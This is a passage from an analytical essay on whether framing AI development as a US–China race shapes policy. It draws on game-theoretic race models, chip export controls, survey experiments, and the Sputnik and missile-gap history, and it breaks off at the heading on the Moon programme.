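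Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly, and one of his examples was the American debate about the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates thought that if the Russians got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two sides could have disagreed about the programme even if they agreed about what the Soviet Union wanted.

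By contrast, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum play down the prize for winning. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 3 if both sides are careful, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1, because of the risks, and for racing alone to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing still does as well as care against a careful rival and better against a racing one, so a state with any doubt about its rival would still race. Their case therefore depends heavily on their other argument, that a rival is less likely to race if the state itself does not.

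### How much care a leader can afford

Care is usually a matter of degree, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models it that way. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

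Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the runner-up accepts defeat, the leader's AI works with probability s, which is the leader's safety level, and the runner-up's average payoff is s(1 − e). To win, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − d, which is then also its chance of success. Cutting is worth it only if s − d is greater than s(1 − e), or s is greater than d/e. So the leader can be as safe as d/e, and no safer, without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it. If d/e is above 1, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

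With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 1 when enmity is 0.2, 0.4 when enmity is 0.5, and 0.2 when enmity is 1. When enmity is 0.5 and the leader's safety level is 0.4, the runner-up gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by accepting defeat and at most 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 by undercutting, so it has no reason to undercut. If the leader chose 0.6, the runner-up would get 0.3 by accepting defeat and almost 0.4 by undercutting. It would therefore cut its precautions, the leader would have to cut its own in response, and both would keep cutting until the leader was back at 0.4.

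The race framing enters this model through enmity. To say that a Chinese success would be a catastrophe for the free world is to say that e is close to 1. Armstrong and colleagues also give a formula for the total risk when capabilities are random. For two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, it puts the chance of disaster at about 42% when enmity is 0.5 and 67% when it is 1. Enmity matters most when the leader has a modest lead. If the teams are level, d is 0 and the leader takes no precautions if there is any enmity at all. If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader can be completely safe, and slightly more hostile talk does no harm.

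Armstrong and colleagues also found that more information can make disaster more likely. With enmity at 1 and the same two teams, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and 67% if everybody knows everything. Better intelligence may therefore not calm a race, even if it corrects exaggerated claims. Jervis expects inspections to have a calming effect when both sides want to cooperate, but those inspections show whether a rival is keeping its word, while the teams here learn how close the rival is. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity instead, through trust, shared technology or joint projects, though they admit that secrecy about capabilities would make trust harder to build.

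### Does going fast help the winner?

All of this assumes that coming first is good. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, published in April 2026, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts distinguishes whether people are racing from whether racing is in their interest, two questions that are often confused. She gives the example of chess champions who play fiercely at an event that awards prizes only for checkers, and who are therefore not at a chess tournament in any sense that matters. She also describes rival cities, each dragging a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can get one. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, and the fact that other cities are pulling is no reason to want the biggest horse.

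In the two-state game, Grace's argument implies a lower payoff for racing. Suppose mutual racing is so dangerous that its payoff is −1, worse than the 0 for being left behind, while the payoff for mutual care is still 4. The effect of hearing that the rival is racing then depends on the other numbers, as the table below shows.

| Racing alone pays | Both racing pays | Care is the better choice when | Effect of hearing that the rival is racing |
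|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | p is above 2/3 | Can turn care into racing |
| 5 | 2 | never | None |
| 3 | −1 | always | None |
| 5 | −1 | p is below 1/2 | Can turn racing into care |

The last row is a game of Chicken, in which a driver who is sure the other will not swerve does better to swerve himself. In that game, a warning that the rival is determined makes a state more cautious. Baliga and Sjöström, in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, reach a similar result for an outside extremist who tries to provoke two players. A hawkish message makes both more hawkish when each wants to match the other's aggression, but it has no effect when each wants to back down if the other is aggressive. Jervis adds that in Chicken both sides try to look immovable, so some boasting about winning the race may be meant to make Beijing give way.

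In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) built a fuller model in which two states either pause work on superintelligence or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both states pause if they think a catastrophe would be terrible enough, and both race if they fear the rival's lead more, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, under some conditions they could either both pause or both race, depending on how much they trust each other, and under others the leader pauses while the laggard races. A pause is easier to sustain if the winner would gain a smaller advantage or if there is doubt that anyone can build superintelligence.

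Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the downsides they perceive, and believe that perceptions are moving in favour of a pause. They cite, among other things, open letters from researchers and polls of the public, which are weak evidence of the views of the officials who would decide. Two members of the group work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Still, their model fits the disagreement over framing well. People who talk about a race emphasise the winner's advantage and the certainty that somebody will build the technology, while people who talk about risk emphasise the harm from losing control of it.

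Mateusz argues that winning the race is worth what racers hope only if the winner can impose its will on the loser without unacceptable losses. The United States could not do that in Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq, though it was far stronger than its opponents. An advocate of racing would answer that superintelligence would give a bigger advantage than the United States had in any of those wars, and we can't settle that from history.

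### What the models assume

Each of these models treats a state as a single decision-maker with settled preferences. Governments don't work that way, and the domestic mechanisms depend on the difference. A president might think p is 0.8 and race anyway, because the coalition that passed the budget expects it or because nobody in the room wants to be the one who objects. Most of the models also assume that states interact only once. Jervis points out that states usually deal with each other in a series of small steps and can watch what happens after each, so a single betrayal does less harm and they have time to correct mistaken beliefs. These benefits mostly disappear if a state believes that the first to build AGI wins for good.

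Armstrong and colleagues also assume that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Some advocates of racing disagree, arguing that researchers learn to align AI mainly by building more capable AI. If they are right, hostile talk would not necessarily make AI less safe by leading developers to sacrifice safety for speed.

None of the models explains how a speech would move p from 0.8 to 0.5. The effect of a speech probably depends on what else the listener knows. A government can count a rival's missiles or warships fairly well, so a speech will not change its estimate by much. It has no comparable way to measure a rival's intention to build AGI, so a speech about that intention can change its estimate more.

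## Does the race framing simply follow incentives that were already there?

Many scholars doubt that the race framing has much effect on state behaviour. They think states would compete over AI however the competition was described, but they disagree about which incentive matters most. Some stress rivalry between states, others profit, and others the domestic groups that gain when the public feels threatened.

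### Rivalry between states

Realists in international relations start from the fact that no authority stands above states to enforce their agreements. They argue that each state therefore has to look after itself, and that a technology that strengthens both armies and economies is too useful to leave to others. Offensive realists conclude that a state will gather as much power as it can. On this view, a rising power will push innovation to catch up and the leading power will try to cut off its rival's supplies, even if nobody frames AI as a race.

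Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis, finds this too fatalistic because it leaves out how each state reacts to the other. He thinks the security dilemma explains more, provided it accounts for rivals not knowing whether a technology is a weapon at all. A neighbour may wonder whether a tank is for attack or defence, but a chip can run an online shop or a missile's guidance system, so a rival has to guess its use from the country that owns it. He argues that the guess depends on how far the country's private companies have to obey the state and how closely its civilian and military industries work together. Where both ties are strong, any civilian advance might end up in a weapon, and rivals will prepare for that.

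China's policies gave American officials ample reason for concern. Under Xi Jinping, the government pursued "military-civil fusion", a policy of drawing on civilian technology for the armed forces, and its 2017 AI plan made this a core mission. Kot argues that as the difference between civilian and military companies faded, Washington moved from restricting particular Chinese buyers to restricting China as a whole.

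Kot's account is probably the best case for the view that framing follows incentives. It explains why American policy became tougher, roughly when it did so, and why it came to cover all of China, without relying on race framing. But in his account, policy depends on what American officials believed about China, and framing could change those beliefs. He also concedes that hostility might have come first, and led officials both to restrict trade and to see the army behind every Chinese company. And he did not study how Beijing judges American companies, so he explains only one side of the rivalry.

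### Competition for customers

AI companies would be racing each other even if China had no AI industry. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes AI as largely a business competition among dozens of private firms, and thinks revenue and market share are the best guide to who is ahead. In his view, people who declare an "arms race" usually want to increase spending, criticise whoever is in office, or promote measures to reduce some risk.

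The spending figures support him. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) reports that four American technology companies were spending $320 billion in 2025, mostly in pursuit of AI. The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, according to Transformer. The figures cover different years and the Pentagon is only part of the government, but the companies' total is more than a hundred times larger. A government so heavily outspent mostly follows its companies. It speeds up permits for data centres because it wants the jobs, the tax revenue and the technology, and it talks about beating China because that is a more inspiring reason than company profits.

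Profit is worse at explaining policies that cost companies money, such as the chip controls of October 2022, which kept American firms out of part of a market they wanted. Lewis also argues that we can do without the phrase "arms race", since nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" 25 years ago, although the internet changed a great deal. But his example is also a problem for the commercial view, because the internet promised enormous profits too. Something besides profit must explain why governments talk about AI so differently, whether that is a strong rival or the habit of describing technology as a contest.

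### People who gain from a threat

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder blamed coalitions of narrow interests for the tendency of great powers to expand until they provoked alliances that defeated them. In Germany before 1914, the navy and heavy industry wanted battleships, while landowners wanted tariffs on grain. The battleships alarmed Britain and the tariffs angered Russia, but the coalition held together because each partner got what it wanted, and none had to want a quarrel with both countries. To win public support, such coalitions spread "myths", for example that attack is easier than defence, or that rivals will back down if threatened.

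Chaim Kaufmann's 2004 study of the case for invading Iraq explains how inflated claims can survive in a democracy with a free press. The president controlled the intelligence and had more authority on foreign policy than his critics, so open debate did not correct the exaggerations.

The AI race framing may also follow existing incentives. Phenomenal World argues that after Biden's social programme collapsed in Congress, he found he could use rivalry with China to win support for expensive industrial policy. Kot discusses a claim by Paul Lushenko and Keith Carter that "tech bros" and other entrepreneurs, who stand to profit when armies buy AI, largely drive the competition. He considers the evidence anecdotal and knows of few studies of how technology companies influence states on international security. Hugo Meijer's history of American technology trade with China gives him more evidence.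 It describes a long struggle between "Control Hawks", a pro-trade camp and a "Run Faster" camp that wanted to stay ahead by selling technology and reinvesting the proceeds. In this account, export policy depends on which camp is winning in Washington.

The domestic version of the sceptics' view assumes that framing has some effect, which the other two versions need not assume. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised over $100 million to support friendly candidates and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Donors would have little reason to pay for a message that had no effect. A sceptic could answer that they are buying access to politicians and that the talk of China is a pretext, and some of it surely is. But if that talk wins over voters and legislators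 who gain nothing themselves, the framing explains their support, even if incentives explain who started the campaign.

Snyder adds that leaders who repeat a myth for long enough may come to believe it, or find that the public will not let them drop it. A framing that leaders first used to win support could therefore keep influencing policy after they lose interest in promoting it.

### Do incentives speak for themselves?

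Constructivists, who study how shared ideas shape what states want, object that all these accounts treat incentives as facts. Nobody can observe that a new chip will shift the balance of power, so people have to interpret what it means, and their interpretation can change. Ingvild Bode, Cecilia Ducci and Pak Lee, whose work Kot reviews, trace how the idea that trade makes capitalist countries peaceful gave way to talk of a "tech war" with China. They think this happened through gradual repetition, without anyone planning it.

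The history of American trade with China offers constructivists some support. In the 1950s the United States embargoed all trade with China, assuming that even civilian goods would help China's army. In the 1980s it sold China torpedoes, artillery-locating radar and equipment for making shells. Realists can explain that reversal easily, because by then both countries feared the Soviet Union. They have more trouble explaining the 1990s, when the Soviet Union was gone and Washington kept relaxing its controls on dual-use goods, even though China had crushed the Tiananmen protests and then put on a show of force near Taiwan. From 1996, American companies could sell Chinese civilian buyers computers with speeds of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without a licence. For military buyers the limit was 2,000.

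Kot argues that America was this lenient because its allies would have sold the goods anyway, American companies wanted the business, and a strong computer industry also served the Pentagon. He also thinks wishful thinking played a part. After the Soviet collapse, many Western observers assumed that trade would make China liberal, and underestimated how much control Beijing had kept over its economy. If so, hope led American officials in the 1990s to see a party-state as a liberalising country. But China did change under Xi, so the later suspicion was partly a response to new facts.

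Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment* (2025), a post on an economics blog, compares American responses to two shocks to national confidence. The United States answered Sputnik, the Soviet satellite, with openness to foreign talent and bold competition. After DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1, the president proposed cutting the National Institutes of Health by nearly 40% and the National Science Foundation by 56%. A follow-up post, *The Sputnik vs. Deep Seek Moment* (2025), attributes the difference to the rise of zero-sum thinking, the belief that one side can gain only if another loses. Stimson Center's *Reverse Sputnik* (2026) draws the same contrast.

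The Sputnik and DeepSeek shocks were not very alike, because the rocket that launched Sputnik could also carry a warhead, whereas DeepSeek had released a model that American companies could download and study. The comparison is also evidence against the view that race talk drives policy, since the White House was talking about a race with China while it proposed to cut research.

Constructivists can show that descriptions matter even though, as Kot complains, they cannot tell a policymaker whether a threat is real. Kot also points out that constructivism is compatible with the view that states pursue their interests rationally, since a state can have learned from others what its interests are. The two views conflict only over whether a different description, with everything else unchanged, would have led to a different policy.

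### How to tell the views apart

The table sets out five kinds of evidence that could help to settle this.

| What one observes | If framing only follows incentives | If framing has its own effect |
|---|---|---|
| The language changes while technology, budgets and the rival's conduct stay the same | Policy stays the same | Policy changes soon afterwards |
| The same framing accompanies opposite policies | Unsurprising, since each group uses the words for its own ends | Surprising, unless framing limits the arguments people can use without deciding who wins |
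| States or agencies with similar incentives use different framings | They act alike | They act differently |
| One rival talks of a race and the other does not | Both compete as hard as their means allow | The one that talks of a race competes harder |
| Researchers vary the wording and nothing else | Choices barely change | Choices change with the wording |

Clean cases of the first kind are rare because officials seldom change their language for no reason. Kot ran into this problem with his own theory. He would like to compare two periods when America was equally hostile to China but could tell civilian companies from military ones more easily in one than in the other. He warns that no such pair may exist.

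Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, is a fairly close comparison. In 2012 a House committee reported that the company had failed to explain its ties to the Chinese government and army. The Commerce Department waited until May 2019 to put Huawei on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to those named. The department mainly cited violations of sanctions on Iran, and the administration also wanted leverage in trade talks. American officials had described Huawei as a threat for seven years without taking this step, and they may have acted when they had another reason to. But officials and foreign governments cited the committee's report throughout that time, so the description may instead have taken years to affect policy.

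A comparison of the United States and China favours the sceptics. The Loop's *US assertiveness, China’s globalism, and the emerging AI governance race* compares the AI policy papers that both governments published in July 2025, which read very differently but share the underlying aims of control, legitimacy and influence. The two states have also used different methods, with America restricting exports and China mainly subsidising its own industry. Kot's explanation is that China had little to withhold that American AI companies needed. That changed in October 2025, when China's commerce ministry announced sweeping export controls on rare earths and critical minerals, Phenomenal World reports, although official Chinese plans had said little about a race to AGI.

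### Experiments that change the words

In an experiment, unlike in historical cases, a researcher can change the wording and keep everything else the same. Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial intelligence* (2019) includes an early experiment of this kind, run within a survey of 2,000 American adults (GovAI, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*). Every respondent first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions. Some respondents, chosen at random, then read one of three short news articles.

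| Article | Message | Person quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalist | America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official |
| Risks of an arms race | The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk |
| Common humanity | The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and AI should serve everyone | Stephen Hawking |

All respondents then rated how much they agreed that America should invest more in military AI to keep up with China, even if this made the arms race worse, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if it had to give up some advantages. Only the article on the risks of an arms race made a clear difference, lowering agreement with military investment by 27%. The nationalist article changed little. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both statements, and their answers to the two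 were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

The result is weaker evidence about race framing than it may seem, because every respondent, including those who read no article, had already read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measures the effect of an extra argument on people who have just read the framing. The nationalist article may have failed because the opening sentence had already persuaded people, or because they agreed with the article beforehand. The Hawking article also had oddly little effect, given that its warning about war was the same as Musk's. The experiment tested three articles on two statements, so the one clear effect out of six could be partly due to chance.

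The closest thing to a test of race wording itself is a survey experiment in China. In *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China*, researchers reminded randomly chosen internet users either of the competition with the United States in AI or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. Those users said they were more willing to share personal data with private companies, especially men and people with a university education. The researchers suspect that nationalism explains the effect.

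Other experiments suggest that such reminders harden attitudes to foreigners. In a country whose hardware industry was under foreign sanctions, Cheng (2026) found that signals of a technological threat to the nation significantly lowered people's warmth towards a foreign AI system. In *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023), Chinese citizens who learned of American protectionism wanted to retaliate against the United States, but they also became less supportive of trade in general. Support also fell in parallel experiments on technology cooperation. That study mainly tested responses to a rival's actions rather than to rhetoric, and people may react more strongly to a tariff than to a speech.

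An American experiment on schools gives a reason to doubt that alarm leads to spending. In *The Consequences of International Comparisons for Public Support of K–12 Education*, respondents who first answered two questions about the country's international competitiveness rated their local schools lower than other respondents did, but were no more willing to spend money on them. Legislators who talk about China to raise money might get the same result.

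Ordinary polls can't show what effect a framing has, but they show that people can accept it without accepting the policies politicians derive from it. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults from the spring of 2025. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated American leadership in AI at 6 or higher, and 78% did the same for monitoring the most capable systems. Among those who chose some form of management for advanced AI, more than half trusted a multinational or public-private partnership most. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership was associated with about 14% higher odds of trusting the American government rather than none of the options, but was not clearly related to trust in a multinational partnership.

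RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), which uses the same survey, reports that people more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. Their view of China therefore seems to come from something other than AI. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that in April 2026 most American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead.

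Few experiments vary race wording about AI, and none of those above tested officials. This is a serious gap because officials know more than the public, have careers at stake and hear such language every day, which could make them either more resistant or more committed. Kim's *When Do Citizens Support Industrial Policy?* describes a project planned for 2026 to 2028, but it will also study citizens. It concerns public support for the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories in America.

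### Chip export controls

Chip exports test the second line of the table, because two administrations used the language of a race while pursuing nearly opposite policies.

For decades, American policy had depended on distinguishing between Chinese buyers. A 2007 rule stated that the government would generally approve dual-use exports for civilian purposes and refuse those that would contribute directly and significantly to China's military. In 2020, American companies exported about $22.6 billion of controlled dual-use technology to China, 97.9% of it without a licence. Meanwhile, by Kot's count, the number of entities on the Entity List for supporting China's military grew from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025. The official reasons for at least 471 Chinese entries include the phrase "military modernization".

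On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration stopped distinguishing between buyers in China and required licences for advanced chips and chip-making equipment going to anyone there. The Commerce Department said the controls would hinder China's weapons, military planning and human rights abuses, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said America was "not seeking a decoupling from China". The administration did not publicly present the controls as a way to win a race, and the aim of reaching AGI first came up mostly in private. Outsiders could see that the controls did more than keep chips from the army, and a semiconductor expert told *The New York Times* that five years earlier he would have called them an act of war.

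In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration went further with a framework that sorted the world into three tiers to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Within four months, the Commerce Department under Trump announced that it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry and the harm to diplomacy (Gupta and Reddie, 2026, *The LLM Mirage*). In December 2025, the Trump administration approved sales of the H200, a high-end Nvidia chip, to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue (Gupta and Reddie, 2026).

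The dispute over the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with Biden's limits, came between those two decisions. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in 2025, then let sales resume after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, personally lobbied the president. Huang argued that America was better off if China depended on American-designed chips than if it had none. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Security experts, including officials from Trump's first term, called the decision "a strategic misstep" that endangered America's lead in AI. That summer, the administration promised in its Action Plan both to win the race and to deny advanced chips to adversaries.

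The race framing did not decide whether China got the chips. One reason, according to *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, is that neither governments nor companies have a clear vision of what winning looks like. Biden's officials could therefore claim to be racing for AGI, and Trump's advisers for market share.

The incentive accounts explain the episode better, though none explains all of it. Nvidia's wish to sell to China cannot account for the change by itself, because the company wanted the same thing under Biden, as the H20's design shows. The difference was that the president was now listening to other people. According to Phenomenal World, David Sacks led a camp close to the big technology companies, which regarded the controls as lost earnings, while the security hawks lost influence. Realists can also point to changed circumstances, since DeepSeek's success had cast doubt on whether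 the controls worked and America needed Chinese minerals.

Gupta and Reddie attribute the reversal to a flaw in the policy, which used computing power as a stand-in for AI "weaponization" without defining what kind the controls should prevent. Officials could therefore loosen the rules without showing that the danger had fallen, and the debate turned into bargaining over industrial advantage. Gupta and Reddie say "security" became a label for whatever threshold suited the moment, and sceptics make a very similar claim about "race".

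The framing may still have affected how people argued. In March 2025, when the government asked for advice on its AI strategy, no major technology company dared to suggest giving China access to leading American hardware, Phenomenal World reports. When Huang did make such a case, he argued that keeping China dependent was in America's interest, and did not cite Nvidia's revenue. The framing may have forced companies to find such an argument before they could get what they wanted. If so, it delayed the sales by a few months at most. Public opinion did not stop the sales either. In 2026 the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* reported that 66% supported and 13% opposed a bill to strengthen congressional oversight of chip exports, though the institute is an advocacy group.

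The best evidence that words mattered is Beijing's reaction to Lutnick's remark about addiction. The remark angered Chinese officials, reminding them of the opium that Britain forced on China in the nineteenth century. They quickly directed developers not to buy H20s, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips. The H20 had not changed, and the American government was willing to allow its export. However, China also wanted customers for its own chipmakers, and might have given the same orders without the remark.

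## What did the fear of losing to the Soviet Union do to American space policy?

The Action Plan's introduction presents the space race as the model for winning in AI. The space race is also a good test of whether race framing matters, because two presidents facing the same rival within four years described the contest differently. Eisenhower refused to call it a race, while Kennedy campaigned on the claim that America was losing it. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet Union kept making advances in the meantime. But historians can read the memos behind the American decisions and listen to some of the meetings, which nobody can yet do for AI.

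The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. In August the Soviets had announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to America. Sputnik could do little except send out a radio signal, but the rocket that launched it made the announcement much easier to believe.

### Eisenhower's refusal to race

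Five days after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, Eisenhower told reporters that Americans had never considered their own satellite programme a race (*The President's News Conference*, 1957). He said he had approved it in 1955 as basic science, that its budget had since grown from $22 million to $110 million, and that nobody had asked for money to speed it up. He said Sputnik had not raised his worries about security by "one iota", though he conceded that the Soviets had powerful rockets and perhaps a psychological advantage. But American missile projects already had top priority in government, which the satellite had never had, and the armed services were spending $5.2 billion a year on research and development.

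A reporter suggested that the United States was "in effect in a race". According to NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone*, the furore over Sputnik took several days to build, as opinion-makers tried to work out what the launch meant for national security. This supports the constructivist view that the launch's meaning depended on how people interpreted it, although the rocket gave good grounds for alarm.

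In November the Soviets launched a much heavier satellite with a dog on board. In December the first American attempt to launch a satellite ended in a televised explosion on the launch pad. By then, politicians and ordinary Americans were demanding more money for defence and science education, the National Archives notes, and the president could not dissuade them.

### What changed in 1958

In February 1958 the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which briefly ran most American space projects. In July Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA as a civilian agency, and in September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. DocsTeach's *Memorandum of Conference with President Eisenhower on October 8, 1957* attributes both laws to concern about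 Soviet competition in high technology.

The education law is the clearest case of framing helping to build a coalition. Supporters of federal aid to education had been losing in Congress for years to opponents who feared federal control of schools, aid to church schools or pressure to end segregation. The law's sponsors, Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, had wanted such aid long before Sputnik, but presenting it as a defence measure gave other members of Congress a reason to vote for it. Stewart McClure, who worked for Hill's committee, later took credit for putting "defense" in the title. The law's loan programme long outlived the alarm over Sputnik and, under another name, made new loans until 2017.

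In 1960, its second full year, NASA spent only about $400 million, or 0.5% of the federal budget. Eisenhower accepted new institutions but would not compete with the Soviet Union over feats in space.

### The missile gap

Fear about missiles was harder to contain. In 1957 Eisenhower had asked the Security Resources Panel, usually called the Gaither committee after its first leader, how best to protect civilians from nuclear attack. On 7 November the panel went well beyond that question, warning him that the Soviet threat might become critical "in 1959 or early 1960", when a surprise missile attack could destroy American bombers on their bases (Security Resources Panel, 1957). It recommended increasing the initial force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600 and building fallout shelters across the country. The panel admitted in a footnote that its figures for Soviet forces could not be precise.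 The *Washington Post* soon published a leaked account of its conclusions.

Five days after the panel reported, the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States expected to have 65 by 1961.

The journalist Fred Kaplan traced the origin of the figure of 500 in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection. Air Force intelligence had earlier predicted that the Soviets would have about 500 long-range bombers, partly because it calculated that they would need that many to destroy their targets in America. CIA analysts undermined this prediction by studying the tail numbers on Soviet bombers, which suggested that the factory made them in batches of five, not ten. Sputnik then allowed the agencies to drop the bomber prediction without changing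 their minds about Soviet intentions, and the Air Force in effect replaced the missing bombers with missiles in its forecasts.

By August 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of the American Atlas missile, knew that a missile needed about twenty tests before it was ready for service. He concluded that the CIA was missing tests, not that its estimate of Soviet missile strength was too high. He took his complaint to Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Air Force secretary who hoped to become president.

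The table shows how the figures fell. The forecasts made in 1960 come from a CIA paper, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The count for September 1961 comes from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published. The last row comes from the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

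| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| Joint estimate, November 1957 | 500 by the end of 1962, or of 1961 with a crash programme |
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 by mid-1961 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 by mid-1961 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 by mid-1961 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 launchers at that time (the Air Force dissented and said about 50) |
| Later historical count | 2 at the end of 1960 |

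All of the forecasts were too high, and the Air Force, which stood to gain the most from a large Soviet force, consistently gave the highest. Kaplan reports that few people took the Army's and Navy's lower forecasts seriously, partly because the two services were competing with the Air Force for money and so had reason to guess low. Everyone could see these incentives, but that did not help them find the right number.

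Both sides talked up Soviet strength. Khrushchev added to American fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether "Americans believed in our power".

In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, Kennedy predicted that the "missile-lag period" would be worst between 1960 and 1964. During his presidential campaign he linked missiles with space. In the advance text of his *Speech of Senator John F. Kennedy, VFW Convention, Detroit, MI* (1960), he listed the Soviet firsts in orbit and said the only possible defence policy could be summed up in the word "first". In the text of *Excerpts of Speech by Senator John F. Kennedy, American Legion Convention* (1960), he warned that the Soviets would soon be "outproducing us two or three to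 one" in missiles.

That ratio is roughly the CIA's or the Air Force's forecast for mid-1961 divided by the 65 Atlas missiles America had planned. With the Army and Navy's forecast, there would have been no gap. Kennedy therefore inflated the threat mainly by choosing among official numbers. The historian Martin Walker, quoted by the History News Network (2004), says Kennedy knew there was no gap. Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, briefed him on Soviet missiles in the middle of the campaign. But the CIA was still forecasting 150, and its first successful photographic satellite, Corona, did not fly until August 1960, so Dulles could hardly have told him that the gap was a myth. The Eisenhower administration also had reasons not to rebut the charge in detail. According to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman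 Deployment*, doing so would have shown Moscow how well American spy planes could see. In 1960, 47% of Americans thought the Russians were ahead in making missiles and rockets.

Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, began looking for the missile gap the day after the inauguration. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Robert McNamara*, he recalled finding after about three weeks that "the gap was in our favor". When he told reporters this in February 1961, the Republican leader in the Senate called the election a fraud and asked for a rerun. Kennedy said it would be "premature" to judge whether a gap existed, a statement that Reeves's *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises* calls a lie. By September, Corona satellite photographs covered enough of the Soviet Union for the intelligence agencies to revise their estimates sharply downward.

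### What America built anyway

Within months of taking office, Kennedy won two extra appropriations from Congress that raised the defence budget by more than 15%. Preble (2004), in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*, argues that his administration kept the myth of a missile gap alive to justify the increase. The myth cannot explain all of the money, because Kennedy also wanted larger conventional forces so that he could respond to a Soviet advance without nuclear war. But the missile force grew too, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs in underground silos and 656 missile launchers on Polaris submarines (McNamara, 1967, *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*). At the height of the alarm, the Gaither panel had asked for an initial force of 600 ICBMs.

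The incentive view explains why the United States had missiles better than it explains how many it had. The country might have built these weapons in any case, since Eisenhower's government had started Polaris and Minuteman and sped up Atlas, an older project, and every nuclear power wants missiles that can survive an attack. McNamara told the National Security Archive that the head of Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000 Minutemen, that the Air Force's chief of staff cut this to 3,000, and that he himself recommended 1,000. He based that number on how many missiles the Soviets could build in seven years, because he did not know what they intended. They built fewer, and America ended up with more than it needed.

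The exaggerated estimates had rested on the same habit of treating what the Soviets could do as what they would do. The Pentagon did not start giving Congress probable figures instead of possible ones until January 1960. The satellites disproved the missile gap, but the reasoning behind it persisted and may have done more than the campaign speeches to keep the programmes large. McNamara defended that reasoning as prudence. Planning for the worst plausible case is safer when a rival hides its plans, but it also makes the rival's own worst-case fears look more plausible. McNamara believed that the American surplus provoked the huge Soviet build-up, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union did have more ICBMs than the United States. The surplus can't be the whole cause, since Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred according to the September 1961 estimate.

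### Why the Moon?

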